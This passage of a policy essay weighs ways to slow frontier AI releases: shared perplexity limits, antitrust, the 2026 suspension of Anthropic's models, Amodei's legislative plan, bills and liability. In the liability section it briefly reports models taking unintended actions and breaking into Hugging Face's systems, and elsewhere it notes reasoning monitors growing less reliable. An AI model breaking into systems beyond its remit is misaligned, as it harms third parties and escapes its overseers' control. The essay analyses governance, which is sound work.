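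Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, quotes the central proposal. Developers would agree not to go past a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. Developers can track the measurements during training, so they would stop before they had a finished and very valuable model waiting for release.

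OpenAI published its past scores without waiting for anyone else, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors. He did not offer to observe a limit alone. In an interview reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), he said that a company that slowed down on its own risked handing control of the technology to whoever didn't. OpenAI has accepted shorter delays alone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

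The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI named no outside body to check the scores. Each developer would test its models on its own private code, so a company that crossed the limit could hide it. If others found out, the company would mainly risk its reputation and the collapse of the agreement.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 77. The one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.77, while the one that splits it into 140 scores 0.55 and seems far past a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and an independent tester could use the same secret passages for every company.

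Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, which is a larger problem that a better measurement would not fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made the same objection on 4 December, when he published his company's scores. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general index of ability.

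Kaplan warned that if developers capped only the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He preferred using several measures together and placing outside evaluators inside each company. Pachocki had also allowed for "other measurements", so the two companies disagree more about how to measure progress and who should check it than about the principle. Mowshowitz thinks the scores are useful even before they are comparable, because they show how fast each company is moving.

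### Competition law

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back new models could look like one. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Askell and colleagues argue that competition law exists to protect the public from collusion such as price fixing, whereas a race in which developers cut safety harms the public. But a court might not accept that defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

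Companies can reduce the legal risk by agreeing on tests and safeguards instead of release dates, and by giving sensitive information to an independent evaluator instead of to each other. An explicit limit on progress would carry less legal risk if the companies had a legal exemption or a government order. On 4 September, the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate, but their statement does not change federal law (New York State Assembly, 2026). The White House accord does not change it either, because the accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

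### Cheating in secret

An agreement that covered only releases would push developers towards training and internal use, which are easier to hide. If a secret breach were worth an extra $150 million to a developer and outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion to deter it.

Evaluators inside the company would raise the chance of detecting a hidden training run, because a large run involves many employees and chips. They would need access to computing records and staff, and the freedom to report what they found. If the company could choose its evaluators and end their contracts, they would depend on its goodwill as much as today's outside testers do.

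Loopholes in an agreement may be a bigger problem than secret violations. A company could stop the first stage of training at the agreed limit, triple its reinforcement learning, and still comply with the wording of Pachocki's proposal, unless the "other measurements" detected the change. Evaluators can report such a change, but the developers would still need a quick way to amend the rules.

### China and other outsiders

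Earlier in 2026, Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democracies stopped. By September he thought that democracies could slow down first without losing their lead, and that governments should then try to reach a wider agreement. The proposal works only if the lead is longer than the delay. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. On that evidence, the signatories would still be ahead after a three-month delay, but probably not after a year or two.

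However, outsiders might also slow down if the leaders did. Some train their models on answers from the leading American models, as Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax has done, and they would have nothing new to copy during a pause. Chinese developers may also be open to restraint. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and held back the weights of its own hacking model for two weeks. But one company's short delay is little evidence that China's government would accept limits on its whole industry or let foreigners verify them.

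### Who gains from a freeze

Karpf's main objection is that the leading AI company should not decide how fast its competitors develop AI. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and a rule that slowed its competitors would have been worth a lot to it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

A limit on the rate of progress helps the leader more than a cap on ability does. Suppose one company scores 100 on some measure of ability, another scores 80, and both gain 20 points every three months. If they agree to stop at 110, the second company catches up in less than five months. If they agree instead to gain only 5 points every three months, the second company stays 20 points behind and takes a year, instead of three months, to reach the leader's present level. Pachocki's limit is of the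 first kind. Karpf's suspicion applies more strongly to Amodei's limit on the rate of progress, which is closer to the second.

Amodei's rivals supported him even though such a limit could have kept them behind. This counts slightly against the charge, but they gave up nothing by supporting him. A fair agreement could let companies that are behind move faster until they caught up, or have someone who owns no shares in any of them set the limit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to proposals for legislation.

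## Laws and government reviews before release

A law can bind developers that would never sign an agreement to slow down. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost the developer $200 million if it waited alone. If its rivals had to wait too, the delay cost it $40 million, which is less than its $50 million share of the harm avoided.

Even under such a law, waiting delays the developer's revenue, and rivals beyond the law's reach may take some of its profit. If they would take more than $10 million, waiting costs the developer more than it saves, and only a penalty will make it comply. A penalty matters even when the law covers every developer because, as with a private agreement, one could gain by releasing early while the others obeyed.

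A mandatory review before release helps foreign companies less if it applies to every company that sells in the country, not only those based there. A Chinese developer would then have to follow American rules to sell to American customers. It could still sell elsewhere without waiting, and Americans could download any model whose weights it had published. But the best downloadable models are still several months behind the leading models, so a one-month wait would hardly put foreign developers ahead.

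### What the existing rules require

The main rules in the United States are an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the second of which takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, the main rules are in the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice.

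| | Who is covered | What must happen before release | Can anyone stop a release? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Models that the National Security Agency's director designates for their hacking ability | Nothing. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days | Not under the order | None |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on the model by the day of release. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments | No | $1 million per violation |
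| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Mainly models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations | Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks. Companies that signed the code also report to the EU's AI Office | No approval is needed, but the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

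Neither state law requires a developer to wait before releasing a model. Under SB 53, a large developer could publish its risk summary and release the model at the same time, even if the summary described serious risks, unless the release would violate the developer's own safety framework.

SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in large developers' frameworks legally binding. But a developer can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this. A law could instead require the year's notice suggested earlier.

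The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to bring it close to California's law, and the final version does not include the ban. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

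The EU requires more, and its rules apply to any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Developers that signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to release a model only if they judged its risks acceptable. But they set their own criteria for acceptable risk and don't need official approval before release. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the AI Act.

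The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion, more than the $1.2 billion estimated earlier as Anthropic's cost of waiting a month. California's maximum fine is less than a thousandth of that estimate. Even the European fine deters a developer only if the developer expects the Commission to discover a violation, prove it and impose a penalty near the maximum.

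### A federal review that developers may decline

Under the executive order, the government uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for the review. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The developer of a qualifying model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends at the first limited release, which may come weeks before a general one.

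Fear of losing to competitors shortened this review, much as it has shortened companies' own tests. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had proposed a 90-day review. It postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could make America less competitive, and the final version allowed 30 days. In mid-August, more than two weeks after the deadline for designing the review, the details were still not public, Axios reported.

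A voluntary review doesn't protect a careful developer from a rival that skips it and launches a month earlier. But Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and invites scrutiny on national security grounds. Anthropic faced severe scrutiny of this kind ten days after Trump signed the order.

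### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter under export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

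Anthropic switched off both models for everyone late that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). It could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department later authorised access for specific trusted partners. It ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*).

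The government's reasons are less clear. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the government acted after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a jailbreak. From what is public, the jailbreak seems to have amounted to asking the model to fix some code. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty program, reviewed a technical account of the jailbreak and called it "the model working as intended".

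The White House considered the jailbreak very serious but kept its evidence classified. The government had not published the letter either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the danger justified the suspension, or rule out that the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which began months earlier, influenced the decision.

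In its letter, the Commerce Department used a separate legal power to impose the kind of licence that the executive order had avoided. The order states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises compulsory licensing, but it leaves the government's other legal powers in place.

### Withdrawal after release and a check before it

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that the US government can stop a model, but officials acted after customers had begun using it, based on their own reading of export law. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a properly governed pause would follow a rule the company had accepted in advance, and would start before release or before the company built the next model.

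If a government withdraws a model after release, attackers may already have used it, and businesses have to replace it at short notice. Defenders lose it too, including those repairing software flaws. Officials can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. But some dangers only become clear in use, so a government that checks models before release still needs a way to withdraw them afterwards.

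The threat of withdrawal can also persuade a developer to accept a government review before release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspension would cost $500 million and that a month of review would cut the chance of one from 50% to 5%. The review would save the developer $225 million on average, which would justify a delay that costs $200 million. If the review only cut the chance from 10% to 5%, it would save $25 million on average, and the developer would skip it. Developers also have to know what might lead to a suspension, and other companies learn very little from an unpublished order based on secret evidence.

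Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Amodei's November plan

Amodei suggested such a process on 30 November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as part of what he called an early outline of possible legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main proposals:

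- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new leading model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company.
- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.
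- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

The waiting period applies only to internal use, so the rule would let a developer sell a new model on the day it finished training. The developer would have another reason to sell immediately, because the chips it had set aside for research with the new model would be free to serve customers. METR's argument about internal models implies that a law delaying only sales would instead encourage heavier internal use. The waiting period therefore slows the race to build the next model but does not relieve the pressure to release the current one early. Relieving that pressure would require compulsory tests and the power to block a release.

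Anthropic promised to try a shorter version alone. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. If it sold the model during those 14 days, a rival could in principle use it for such research first. Anthropic has some protection against this because Fable 5 already limits the help it gives with building a competitor's leading model.

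Two estimates suggest that the waits would delay advanced AI by months rather than years. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, simulates how AI might speed up its own development. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The rough agreement between the two estimates is not strong evidence, because both come from one simulation of events that may never happen.

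The reason the delays are short is easier to trust: researchers keep using their previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. If the new model makes research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old one achieves as much as 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by 10 days. Each later generation has its own wait, and the delays add up. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and by these estimates the waiting period would add about four months. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks without stopping its other research. Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

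### Anthropic's leaked bill

The November plan was much stricter than draft legislation that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web.

| | Leaked October draft | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no licence | Need a licence, unless a government agency does the testing |
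| Blocking a model | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | The government can block an unacceptable risk through an administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Lets states go further in most areas |

The draft's standard for blocking a model could have applied far too late. If tests showed a 3% chance that a model would cause $50 billion of harm within the next two years, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, but a judge might well decide that the harm was not imminent.

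After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei later said some congressional offices had asked the company to turn its ideas into legislative text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that his staff had gone beyond their task and that he had not read the result. The legislative text that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence of what the company wants than an essay, because a bill commits it to more.

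### Too weak, or too convenient for Anthropic?

Some safety advocates found even the November plan inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the offer of 14 days and thinks development has to stop. Lifland welcomes most of the proposals but believes making advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

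Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can make it safe. He presents the 14 days as a small first step. The disagreement is mostly about how long the remaining safety research will take, which nobody can reliably estimate.

Lifland also prefers to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, while Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safeguards are good enough, because standards such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" leave much room for interpretation. But a cap would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research, and it would become less effective as better methods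 let companies do more with the same computing power.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the opposite objection and called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself. Rules can favor large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same for companies of every size. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million.

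Other leading developers don't seem to think that the plan would mainly benefit Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. This only partly answers Sacks, because the largest companies could all gain at the expense of smaller ones. A better answer is that Amodei wants to keep developers liable and let states pass tougher laws, and a company seeking protection wouldn't normally request either. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as California did from some of its rules.

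The waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Whether it would help or hurt Anthropic depends on which model is the baseline for comparison, a detail its critics have paid little attention to. If the baseline is the best model in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. If it is the developer's own previous model, every developer has to wait, and the leader keeps its lead.

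### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that go further than any American law on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, which comes closest to Amodei's idea of pacing.

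The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is how slowly it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. By comparison, Anthropic replaced its top public model three times in the seven months after it announced Mythos Preview.

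Congress may not pass any of the three bills. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have shown interest in regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. States could move sooner. In November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

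The White House has asked for more than its June order did, giving leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor can identify missing tests, but only someone with the power to block a release can make the developer complete them.

### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers can also let the developer choose the release date but make it pay for more of the harm, which raises s in the inequality s × d × H > m. The SAFE AI Act would do this by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened when models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

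Amodei prefers ordinary negligence law, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He says obeying a safety law should not excuse a company that was negligent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital, but thinks it is not enough without regulation because companies' incentives differ from the public's.

The choice between these rules affects how long a developer waits. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier example, a month of testing costs at most $300 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, so releasing without it would be careless. A developer that waited would then owe nothing if a disaster still happened, while one that skipped the testing would be liable for the full 3% risk of disaster, not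 just the one percentage point that testing removes.

| Rule | Expected payments that waiting avoids, if the developer pays for a tenth of the harm | Share of the harm that would make it wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pays whether or not it was careless | $50 million | Over 40% |
| Pays only if it was careless | $150 million | Over 13% |

In this example, negligence law gives developers the stronger incentive to delay release, but only if judges can later work out how much risk another month would have removed, which developers often can't do themselves. Negligence law also gives a careful developer no financial reason to reduce the remaining 2% risk, or $1 billion in expected harm. If developers must pay for every accident, they still have a financial reason to make their models safer, and victims don't have to prove carelessness.

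Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. The government could address this by requiring developers to buy insurance before they release a model. Suppose a developer needed $20 billion of cover, and its insurer believed a month of testing would cut the chance of a full claim from 3% to 2%. A fair premium would fall from $600 million to $400 million, so the developer would recover the $200 million cost of waiting. It would also see the saving immediately, instead of having to weigh next quarter's sales against a possible future lawsuit.

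Insurers are already reluctant to cover AI risks, so a strict insurance requirement could effectively ban advanced models without Congress voting for a ban. The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress later amended it, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident. The Act also caps the total they pay, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents.
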